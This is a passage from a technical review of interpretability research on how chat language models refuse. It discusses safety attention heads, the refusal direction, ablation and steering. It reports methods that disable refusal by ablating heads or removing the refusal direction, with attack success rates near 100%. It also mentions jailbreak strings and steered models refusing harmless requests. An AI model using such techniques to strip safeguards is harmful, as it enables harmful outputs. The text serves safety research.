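These figures depend heavily on the prompt format. They come from plain question-and-answer prompts, without Llama 2's own chat template. With that template and a system prompt (general instructions placed before the conversation), the unaltered model answered none of the harmful requests, and ablation raised the rate to just over 0.3. The scoring checked for refusal phrases and excluded very short or repetitive replies.

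Zhou and colleagues extended the score to find heads that matter across a whole set of requests. They collected the last layer's activations for every harmful request and found the main directions in which those activations vary. They then ablated a head, repeated the calculation, and measured the angles between the old and new directions. Larger angles mean the head has more influence on how the model represents harmful requests.

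The search algorithm Sahara uses this score to build a group of heads. It ablates each head in turn and adds the one with the largest effect to the group. It then repeats the test on the remaining heads with the chosen ones still ablated, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. Because the score doesn't require full replies, the search took about 6 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate a reply for every ablation.

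Zhou and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat individually and found that most had a negligible effect. The most important head overall was head 26 in layer 2, which they write as 2-26. Ablating more heads together increased the attack success rate only up to a point. On one set of requests, the rate rose by 0.63 with one head ablated, 0.72 with three and 0.66 with five. The decline occurred because the model began to produce meaningless strings when too many heads were ablated, and the scoring counted these as failed attacks, not because the model became safer.

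The ablation also affected the model's behavior after the first few words of a reply. When Zhou and colleagues started each reply with "Sure, here is", the unaltered model gave a harmful answer 35–47% of the time, depending on the set of requests. In the other cases it avoided one, sometimes by changing course partway through. Ablating the safety head raised the rate of harmful answers to 68–76%.

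Safety training may have done little to create these heads. The most important heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B overlap considerably. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, the chat model remained nearly as safe.

### Flattening a head's attention and shrinking its output

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhou and colleagues found large effects only when they ablated a head by flattening its attention. A flattened head gives equal weight to every position it can attend to, so it can no longer pick out words such as "break into". It still adds a vector to the residual stream, but that vector reflects an average of the whole prompt.

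They also tried shrinking a head's output to almost nothing, which is nearly the same as zero ablation. The table shows how much each method raised the attack success rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| How they chose the heads | Ablation | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole set of requests | Flattened attention | +0.68 | +0.63 |
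| For the whole set of requests | Shrunken output | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| For each request separately | Flattened attention | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| For each request separately | Shrunken output | +0.22 | +0.30 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the prompt, which an evenly weighted average loses. They think shrinking a head's output has a weak effect because other parts of the model may make up for it.

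However, shrinking a head's output to almost nothing also removes its information about dangerous words. If refusal depended on that information, shrinking the output should reduce refusals as much as flattening the attention does. A more likely explanation is that flattening the attention makes the head's output misleading. Later layers receive a full-strength signal with the dangerous words averaged away, which may cause them to process the request as an ordinary one. In that case, the experiment shows that a misleading output from head 2-26 can stop a refusal, which is weaker than showing that refusal needs the head.

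The two methods also rank the heads differently, and their top-ten lists for Llama-2-7B-Chat barely overlap. Their effects differ less consistently in Vicuna-7B. For heads chosen across the whole set, flattening raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench by 0.33, while shrinking raised it by 0.08. On Malicious Instruct, shrinking raised it slightly more, by 0.13 compared with 0.11 for flattening.

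Removing heads completely can still weaken refusal. Deng and colleagues used patching to find safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then zeroed them. Zeroing three of them raised the attack success rate from 16% to 34% on AdvBench, from 26% to 38% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 75% on Malicious Instruct. Zeroing random heads changed the rate by no more than two percentage points. The safety heads therefore contribute to refusal, but without those three the model still resisted most of the requests it had resisted before.

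The largest effects again come from changing the heads' outputs. Yin and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95% by suppressing the refusal signal in just eight early heads. They say this is sufficient to bypass refusal, but caution that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

### Heads that can start a refusal

Earlier patching experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat looked for heads that were sufficient to make the model refuse a harmless request. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object they asked how to make, such as a bomb or a pie, so patching would mainly reveal components that responded to the object. They measured refusal as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure".

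They began by patching the whole residual stream, one position and layer at a time. Two of the strong effects were easy to explain, since patching early layers at the object's position replaced the pie with a bomb, and patching late layers at the last position replaced the model's output. They also found a strong effect in layers 5–15 at one of the template tokens that follow the request. Patching there made the model refuse, although it still treated the request as being about a pie. The activation at that token evidently carried information about harm separately from information about the object.

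Attention heads in layers 5–10 produced most of this signal, and six of them stood out. Patching only those six heads, at only that token, pushed the model toward refusal. Doubling their contribution made the model explicitly refuse harmless requests. In one reply, it declined to explain how to make a pie because doing so could promote unhealthy eating.

The model still refused harmful requests strongly when the researchers tried to suppress the same six heads, so these heads were not necessary for refusal. This matches the circuit in which either detector is enough, so other heads probably carry a similar signal. Subtracting the six heads' average signal from the residual stream did stop refusals, perhaps because it also cancelled what other components had written in the same direction.

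These experiments were preliminary. They used 32 short requests about making things, and the clearest refusals required activations twice as strong as normal. Some further tests with different prompt templates gave similar results, and four heads appeared in all of them.

### Three answers for one model

Llama-2-7B-Chat now has three different answers to the question of which heads control refusal.

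| Location | Method | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 (head 2-26) | Flatten one head's attention on harmful prompts | Disrupting this head can stop a refusal |
| Layers 5–10 (six heads) | Copy activations from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones | These heads can start a refusal |
| Layer 21 (L21H14) | Split the final logits among the components | This head directly favours "Sorry" over "Sure" |

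Differences in how researchers number layers cannot explain the disagreement, because the three locations would still be well apart if one were off by a layer. He and colleagues count from 0, so L21H14 is in the model's 22nd layer. Zhou and colleagues don't say how they count. The loops in their pseudocode start at 1, but software usually numbers layers from 0, so head 2-26 could be in the second or third layer. The numbering convention for the patching experiments is also unstated.

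The methods explain this. Flattening a head in layer 2 can affect nearly the whole model, so early heads have the most opportunity to change the result. The method also doesn't compare against a harmless prompt, so it could select a head that helps the model read any request. The safety heads can't only be doing that, because ablating them only slightly lowered the model's scores on five general tests of reading and reasoning.

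The patching experiments compared requests that differed only in the object, so they would miss a head that behaved the same way on both, even if the model needed it to understand the sentence. They also searched for heads at a template token after the request, where a head can add a harm signal only if it or an earlier component has already picked up the relevant words. This favours heads in the middle of the process.

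Direct attribution found L21H14 because the method tends to pick out heads near the output. There, many components contribute to the output in the same direction, so removing one may make little difference. Zhou and colleagues flattened every head, including L21H14, but they single out only 2-26 as crucial in this model.

All three sets of heads could belong to one pathway. Early heads might gather the words that make a request dangerous, heads in layers 5–10 might carry a harm signal to the template tokens, and L21H14 might help turn that signal into an apology. None of these experiments tested the connections between these heads. Path patching could test them, because it changes the input one component receives from another while leaving the rest of the model alone. If the pathway exists, flattening head 2-26 should weaken the signal from the six middle heads, and weakening that signal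 should reduce L21H14's output.

### Features that switch on when others are removed

Ablation can understate a component's importance, because other components may partly compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these backup components to the circuit in which either detector is enough, and cite *The Hydra Effect* for a figure of about 70% compensation. If a head adds 1.0 to the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" and a backup restores 0.7, removing the head narrows the gap by only 0.3. The gap of 2 in the earlier example would shrink to 1.7, and the reply would still begin with "Sorry".

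In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in refusal. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They started with features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction, then kept those whose removal substantially changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I".

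This left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them led Llama to give harmful answers to 70% of 861 harmful prompts, and Gemma to 33%. As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

They then checked whether the selected features were active on the prompts and found that 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were not. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, yet when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, harmful answers fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features let the inactive ones switch on and compensate.

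When only the active features in Llama were removed, 74% of the redundant ones switched on at special tokens, nearly all of them at the token that marks the beginning of the text. In Gemma, the activity was spread over many tokens. Artificially activating the redundant features on harmless requests made Gemma describe meditation as harmful or refuse to discuss it, so at least some of them can influence refusal. Llama's replies instead became garbled and repeated the word "no".

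The features in Llama are hard to interpret as backup detectors of harm because they are active on the first token, which can't receive information from the request that follows it. The descriptions of many redundant features also refer to punctuation or programming syntax. The ablation may instead have disturbed a more general process that refusal depends on. Prakash and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so the exact counts may not be reproducible.

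Redundancy weakens conclusions drawn from removing one component at a time. If two heads can replace each other, each will look unnecessary when removed alone, even though removing both would stop the refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat has more than 520,000 pairs of heads, so testing every pair takes a lot of compute, and testing every larger group is infeasible. Sahara tests groups, but it chooses the first head by its individual effect, so it can overlook a pair that matters only in combination. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also names this kind of self-repair as a limit on what ablation can achieve in reasoning models.

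If ablating a head stops a refusal, the model needed that head under the tested conditions, which include what replaced the head's output and how much other components compensated for its loss. The model may not need the same head with another prompt format or another kind of ablation, as the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat show.

### Searching for a whole circuit at once

*SafeSeek* tests a model's heads and neurons together instead of one by one, so it can find components that matter only as a group. Yu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to every head and neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then used training to decide which switches to turn off. They define neurons broadly, to include individual outputs of the weight matrices in both attention and MLP layers. The goal of training was to separate a small circuit that would refuse harmful requests from a large remainder that would answer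 them, with penalties for size and overlap.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 3.03% of heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks not used in the search, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The altered model scored 5.5 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the removed parts also had uses other than refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 99.2%.

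Removing heads alone had a weaker effect. When Yu and colleagues restricted their search to heads in Llama-3.1-8B, removing 8.89% of them brought the attack success rate to only 60.2% and lowered the MMLU score by 10.4 points. A search restricted to neurons reached 96.1% by removing 0.32% of them. Much of what refusal depends on therefore seems to lie outside any small set of whole heads. The result doesn't show that MLP layers alone are responsible, because these neurons include parts of attention layers.

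Yu and colleagues also tested whether a small circuit was enough on its own, by switching off all but 0.32% of Llama's heads and 1.38% of its neurons. The attack success rate was 0% on both sets of harmful requests, and they conclude that the circuit is enough to enforce safe behaviour. But they ran this test only on harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything or produced harmless nonsense would get the same score. Nonsense is a serious possibility with over 98% of the components switched off.

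The two tests also used different circuits, so the results do not establish that one set of components is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing a circuit with 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons broke refusal, while the circuit that supposedly preserved it had about a tenth as many heads and nearly twice as many neurons.

### Training refusal into more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, a jailbreak may need to disrupt only those. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this weakness through training. They first ranked heads in four chat models by how strongly each head's output at the last token lined up with the refusal direction, then ablated the highest-ranked heads for each harmful prompt.

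Harmful replies became much more common as more heads were ablated. The published examples involve ablating 20 to 50 heads out of roughly a thousand. With about 200 heads ablated, replies became very short or incoherent. In Qwen-7B, 46% of replies at 200 heads began by apologising and saying that the model was not sure what the user meant. Huang and colleagues interpret this as confusion rather than restored safety, although a simple search for "I'm sorry" would count these replies as refusals.

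In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the highest-ranked heads were mainly in the middle and upper layers, including several in layers 12 and 16. Huang and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues found early heads instead. Much of the difference comes from the ranking method, which, like direct attribution, can miss early heads that supply information to later ones. The score also ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal can rank as highly as one that supports it.

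The training method is a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. Huang and colleagues trained each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with a 50% chance at every step. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on its normal replies to harmless instructions with all heads active. After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as they switched off more heads.

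The trained models also resisted jailbreaks far better. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after training for four attacks.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

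This improvement came with little change in how often the models refused harmless requests. On a set of harmless prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 79% to 81% in Llama-2-7B and fell slightly in the other three models. MMLU scores changed by no more than 1.2 points.

The results are less conclusive about why the training worked. Huang and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on the same replies without dropout, so some of the added resistance could come from the extra training to refuse. Training models with and without dropout for the same number of steps would show how much of the resistance depends on spreading refusal over more heads.

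## The refusal direction and the components that build it

Huang and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output lined up with the refusal direction, and Yin and colleagues traced the direction to heads in the first few layers. The direction summarises what many components add to the residual stream. Because it is a single vector, researchers can add or remove it to change those components' combined signal without first working out which ones matter. Changing activations this way while the model runs is called steering.

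### A difference between two averages

At a given layer and token, Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction r from the average activations μ on harmful and harmless requests:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The length of r shows how far apart the averages are. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. To push the model toward refusal, they add r to the residual stream x:

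x′ = x + r

To remove the direction, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

A two-dimensional example shows both operations. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful one. To remove the direction from the activation x = (5, 0), compute r̂ · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 and subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). The result, (3.2, −2.4), has nothing left along the direction, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

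Removing r̂ sets an activation's component along that direction to 0, rather than to its typical value for harmless prompts. In the example, the average component is 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones. Removal therefore resembles zero ablation of a head more than mean ablation, and it can push activations outside their normal range.

Arditi and colleagues add r only at the layer it came from, but they remove it at every layer. Both changes apply to all tokens. Removal therefore also erases whatever later components write along the direction, so we cannot tell from its success which layers normally write it.

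Each combination of layer and template token after the request gives a slightly different r. Arditi and colleagues tested these candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts left out of the averages. They chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else in the model. They describe the result as an existence proof, because they searched for one vector that works and did not check how many others would.

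### Thirteen chat models

The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and produce harmful text. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally lists them, but with the direction added it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Editing a model's weights can permanently remove the direction, with the same effect on its replies.

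The altered models otherwise worked much as before. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of the test's topics, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

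They conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results for Llama 2 suggest an exception. On another set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction from the 7B model gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one. In the 70B model, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. In Qwen 7B, by contrast, the rate was 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with the default one. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone did not explain the difference. Llama 2 evidently can avoid harmful answers without relying on this one direction.

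The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when researchers add or remove it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Later experiments found separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing.

### Which components write the direction

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the refusal direction is too. Researchers can measure each component's share by projecting its output onto that direction. This method is direct attribution, using the refusal direction instead of the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure".

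Arditi and colleagues used this method on Qwen 1.8B and selected the eight heads that write most strongly along the direction. When the model is given a harmful request, these heads mostly attend to the request itself. When they appended a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, the heads attended to that string instead, and their output along the direction fell sharply. A random string of the same length had much less effect. The experiment covered one model and one such string.

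Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used interventions to look for the components that write the refusal direction. In each of four models, they found the layer where removing the direction most increased the attack success rate, which was 43–53% of the way up the stack. They then considered every component before that layer: the token embeddings and each earlier attention or MLP layer, or 27 to 39 components per model. They treated each attention layer as a single unit, so the study did not distinguish individual heads.

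The experiment removed the direction from the outputs of individual components before they joined the residual stream, rather than from the stream itself. The aim was to find which components had to be altered to get the full effect. With 39 components there are about 550 billion possible sets, so the search used elimination in two stages.

Both stages start with a set of altered components and return them to normal one at a time. The first stage uses only activations. At each step, it restores the component that contributes least to reducing the projection of harmful prompts' activations onto the refusal direction at the chosen layer. It stops when restoring another would leave less than 95% of the reduction achieved by altering the whole starting set. The second stage generates replies and restores the component whose restoration lowers the attack success rate least, until any further step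 would lower it by more than five percentage points.

The table shows the sets that remained. Siu and colleagues measured each set's effect on 512 harmful prompts held out from the search and expressed it as a share of the effect of removing the direction from the whole residual stream at the chosen layer.

| Model | Attention layers | MLP layers | Share of earlier components | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
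| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |

Removing the direction only from the components outside each set gave an attack success rate of 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, so the selected components account for nearly all of the effect in those models. The rate was 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, where the remaining components also carry some of the signal.

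Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient, meaning that altering them is enough to stop refusals. In patching terms, this is evidence that the set's combined signal is necessary for refusal. It does not show that the set could produce a refusal by itself, because they did not try to make the models refuse harmless requests.

Redundancy also complicated the search, as it does head ablation. At the beginning of the second stage, restoring any one component made almost no difference, and individual components became important only after many others had been removed. On 55–73% of steps, at least two components were tied to within half a percentage point. When Siu and colleagues broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run for a given model, while the others varied.

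The results depend more on the stopping rules than Siu and colleagues acknowledge. According to their own figures, lowering the first-stage threshold from 95% to 90% reduced attack success by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models, although they write that it stays within about five points across all the thresholds they tried. The exact share of components therefore depends partly on how much of the effect one chooses to keep.

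### What attention and MLP layers contribute

In all four models, the largest single contributions to the direction come from attention layers, even though the selected sets contain 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers. In Mistral and Qwen, one attention layer seven to ten layers below the chosen layer contributes more than many closer layers. MLP contributions are smaller and more evenly spread. The selected components account for 50–63% of the direction, and the rest comes from many small contributions outside the sets.

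Much of the contrast between the two kinds of layer comes from their output on harmless prompts. MLP layers generally push toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, so most of their output cancels when researchers subtract the average for one kind of prompt from the average for the other. Attention layers push toward refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones their output tends to be unrelated to the refusal direction or opposed to it. Siu and colleagues suggest that MLP layers supply a constant refusal signal, which attention adjusts according to the request.

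In Qwen3-4B, MLP layers 12 and 14 made negative contributions, so Siu and colleagues describe them as writing against refusal. Removing the direction from such a layer should then make refusal more likely, yet leaving one of these layers unaltered lowered the attack success rate by about ten points. The constant signal probably explains this. A layer's contribution is its push toward refusal on harmful prompts minus its push on harmless ones, so a layer that pushes toward refusal on every prompt, but slightly harder on harmless ones, has a negative contribution. Removing the direction eliminates the whole push, not just the difference.

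All of these findings concern components before the chosen layer, in roughly the lower half of each model. The study therefore doesn't show which heads or MLP layers matter near the output, where direct attribution found L21H14 in Llama-2-7B. But in these models, the upper layers rarely restore a refusal once the earlier signal is gone. When Siu and colleagues altered all the earlier components and left the later ones alone, 83–96% of harmful prompts received harmful answers.

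### How many dimensions carry the signal

Siu and colleagues also tested whether the refusal signal is concentrated in some of the residual stream's dimensions (the individual numbers in each vector). They kept just enough of the dimensions where r is largest to account for 95% of its squared length, and ignored the rest when removing the direction. This took 51–54% of the dimensions and preserved nearly all of the effect of removing the full direction. They interpret this as sparsity, and as a sign that the refusal direction lines up with particular dimensions.

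The evidence for this is weak. If a vector's coordinates were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the largest 55% or so would account for 95% of its squared length. The refusal direction is barely more concentrated. Siu and colleagues themselves describe its coordinates as roughly normally distributed, apart from a few very large values.

Their main control is also inconclusive. They rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and found that steering fell to 0.6–11.2% of its usual effect. But a randomly rotated refusal direction is a random direction, which would probably fail to steer the model even with all its coordinates kept.

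Restricting the intervention reduced damage to other abilities in one model, Phi-4-mini. Removing the direction from all the earlier components lowered its scores by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 points on a set of school maths problems. Removing it from only the selected components and dimensions lowered them by 2.0 and 1.4 points. In the other three models, both versions lowered scores by less than three points on either test. Phi-4-mini apparently uses the same direction for much more than refusal.

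### How steering reaches the reply

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied the components above the steering layer, which Siu and colleagues left out. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, each at a layer near the middle of the model.

They treated each model as a network of edges, each linking the output of one component to the input of a later one. For a given text, they compared the activations with and without steering, then estimated how much each edge contributed to the change in the next token. Qwen3-8B has 195,865 edges above the steering layer, so they used gradients to approximate the effect of patching each one. They repeated the comparison at every point in the reply where the steered and unsteered models preferred different tokens, so the results cover more than the opening words.

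Between 8% and 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on the logits, while the remaining edges recovered almost none of it. Steering therefore acts through a small part of the network, although 8% of the edges in Qwen3-8B is still about 16,000.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether steering works by changing where heads attend, what they copy or what MLP layers receive. They blocked these changes one at a time and generated new replies. The table shows how much each block reduced steering's effect on refusal, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and over harmful and harmless prompts.

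| What they blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| All changes to the information that heads copy | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| The vector's direct effect on the copied information | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45.2 | 23–76 |

Steering thus works mainly by changing what heads copy and what MLP layers receive. It has little need to change where heads attend.

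Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every token and a head's attention weights always sum to 1. So apart from rescaling, the head copies the same amount of the added vector wherever it attends. In an ordinary refusal, the dangerous words appear at only a few positions, and some head has to attend to them. The appended string in Qwen 1.8B prevented refusal by disrupting that step. Attention weights can therefore matter little for steering and still be essential when the model reads a harmful request.

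The logit lens gives some idea of what the heads do with the added vector. In Gemma, L16H1 converts it into words similar to "forbidden", while L17H6 promotes words related to harm only when the sign of its output is flipped. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two heads oppose each other as a side effect of the model packing many concepts into the same dimensions.

They also found better evidence that a few dimensions matter. They kept the coordinates of the vector with the strongest estimated effect on the reply, rather than the largest ones. This let them set 85% of the coordinates to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while preserving most of the vector's effect. In Llama, keeping only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates lowered the attack success rate on one set of harmful prompts by only about 5%. However, dropping 40% of the coordinates at random also weakened the effect only slightly,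 so the signal is redundant as well as concentrated.

### Refusing because of harm and refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these refusals use the same components as safety refusals. The researchers wrote 213 groups of four closely matched requests. In one group, every request is for a phone number. A model should refuse to give the number of a character in a novel because it doesn't know one, and the number of a resident in the user's apartment building for safety reasons. It should answer the requests for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

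They studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on the answerable requests from the average on the matched refused ones. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity peaked at 0.70–0.79, at a layer between a quarter and half of the way up the stack.

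The overlap is asymmetrical. Probes trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe counterparts also separated unanswerable requests from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy. Probes trained on the unanswerable requests reached only 58–63% on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared signal. A simpler explanation is possible, because many unanswerable requests mention something fictional. A probe can learn to detect that, which doesn't help with unsafe requests about real people.

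The shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes", "sure" and "certainly". In the further-trained versions of Llama and Qwen, the five heads that write most strongly along it are in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma, they are spread from 12% to 60% of the way through the layers. Ablating the five heads reduced the signal along the shared direction more than ablating random heads did, and patching their activations into runs on answerable requests increased it. These tests measured activations, not replies, so they show that the heads write the shared signal but not that refusal depends on them.

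The two kinds of refusal differ mostly in the final layers, where knowledge refusals promote words such as "presently" and safety refusals promote words such as "illegal" and "privacy". MLP layers in the last tenth of the model contribute more to the part of the signal specific to knowledge refusals when the request is unanswerable than when it is unsafe. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

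This specific signal may be less concentrated in the late layers than it appears. Son and colleagues took its direction from the final layer and looked for it in earlier ones, which favours layers near the end. They found a similar late concentration when they took the direction from several other layers, but they did not correct for activation size, which usually grows toward the output and would make late differences look larger.

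### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that several independent directions can control refusal and that these directions form cones. A cone contains every vector made by adding non-negative multiples of its edge directions. If all the vectors in a cone affect refusal, the direction that Arditi and colleagues selected is one of many that work. This would be consistent with Arditi and colleagues' experiments, which showed that one direction can control refusal but did not test whether others could.

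A cone of refusal directions can appear even if refusal depends on only one signal. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and a higher value increases refusal. Adding (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8) then has the same effect on refusal, although the cosine similarity of these vectors is −0.28. Every vector in the cone between them also increases refusal. The number of directions that work for steering is therefore little evidence of how many signals the model uses. The claim that the directions are independent is stronger, because it implies that they affect the reply in different ways.

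Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that quite different directions can act through the same later components. They compared the difference of averages with two vectors they had trained, one to predict suitable replies and the other to make them more likely than unsuitable ones. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10–0.42, yet the important edges for one overlapped with those for another by about 90% or more. The edges found with one vector could also carry most of the effect of another, while random sets of edges twice as large carried less than 10%.

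In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some were about safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot perform, questions that treat it as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They computed a direction for each category from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

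In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were nearly unrelated. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from new prompts in the same category, the similarity was at least 0.95 on average. The differences between categories are therefore not a result of small samples.

Adding any of these directions nevertheless changed refusal rates in much the same way. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones with every direction. Rates that close to 100% would hide most differences between directions, so a weaker setting in Llama is more informative. Without steering, Llama refused 44% of a set of harmful requests and 26% of a set of harmless ones. With steering, it refused 46–60% of the harmful requests and 30–34% of the harmless ones, depending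 on which of the 11 directions was added.

Removing the directions showed the differences between them much more clearly. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that each model normally refused and counted how many it stopped refusing after they removed a direction. They also tested a mixed direction, computed from prompts in all 11 categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
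|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 categories | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixed direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The success of the mixed direction suggests that the categories' directions share a common part. Suppose each direction consists of this shared part plus an unrelated part of its own, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two directions. Removing one direction then halves a signal along the shared part. In an average of all 11, the unrelated parts mostly cancel out, so removing the average leaves only about 8% of that signal. One direction can then control most refusals even though each category has its own.

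The low figures for single categories are harder to reconcile with other results. Joad and colleagues also report that when they removed a direction computed from safety prompts, safety refusals collapsed, while 30–50% of refusals in several other categories remained. Yet in the comparison above, the direction from their general safety set stopped only 1.8–14.1% of refusals, although about two thirds of the requests came from safety-related categories. Arditi and colleagues obtained much larger effects from safety prompts alone. They searched every layer and template token for the most effective vector, whereas Joad and colleagues used one layer and token per model for all categories. A poor choice of layer or token could therefore explain some of the gap.

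Evidence from sparse autoencoders also suggests a shared core. For each of 11 categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features in Gemma that best distinguished refused requests from answered ones. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. Some of this overlap may be due to ten of the categories using the same pool of harmless prompts.

The category directions differed most clearly in the reasons they led models to give for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for incomplete questions replied that it didn't understand. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it explained that it was an AI and could not steal. Across 25 harmful requests, this second direction made Gemma cite its own limitations in every refusal. Llama and Qwen followed the categories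 less closely, and still most often cited safety when steered with the same direction.

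## Heads that trigger refusal and heads that amplify it

The searches in Llama-2-7B-Chat found heads at several depths but didn't test whether the later heads depend on the earlier ones. Frank tested for such dependence, mainly in Qwen3-8B, and describes a three-stage chain. By layers 15–16, the residual stream indicates that the prompt is about a sensitive subject. Head L17H17, the trigger, responds to this and adds a small signal. Heads in layers 22–23, the amplifiers, respond to that signal and push harder toward refusal. Frank looked for similar heads in twelve models from six labs, but tested the full chain in only three of them.

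### Political censorship as a test case

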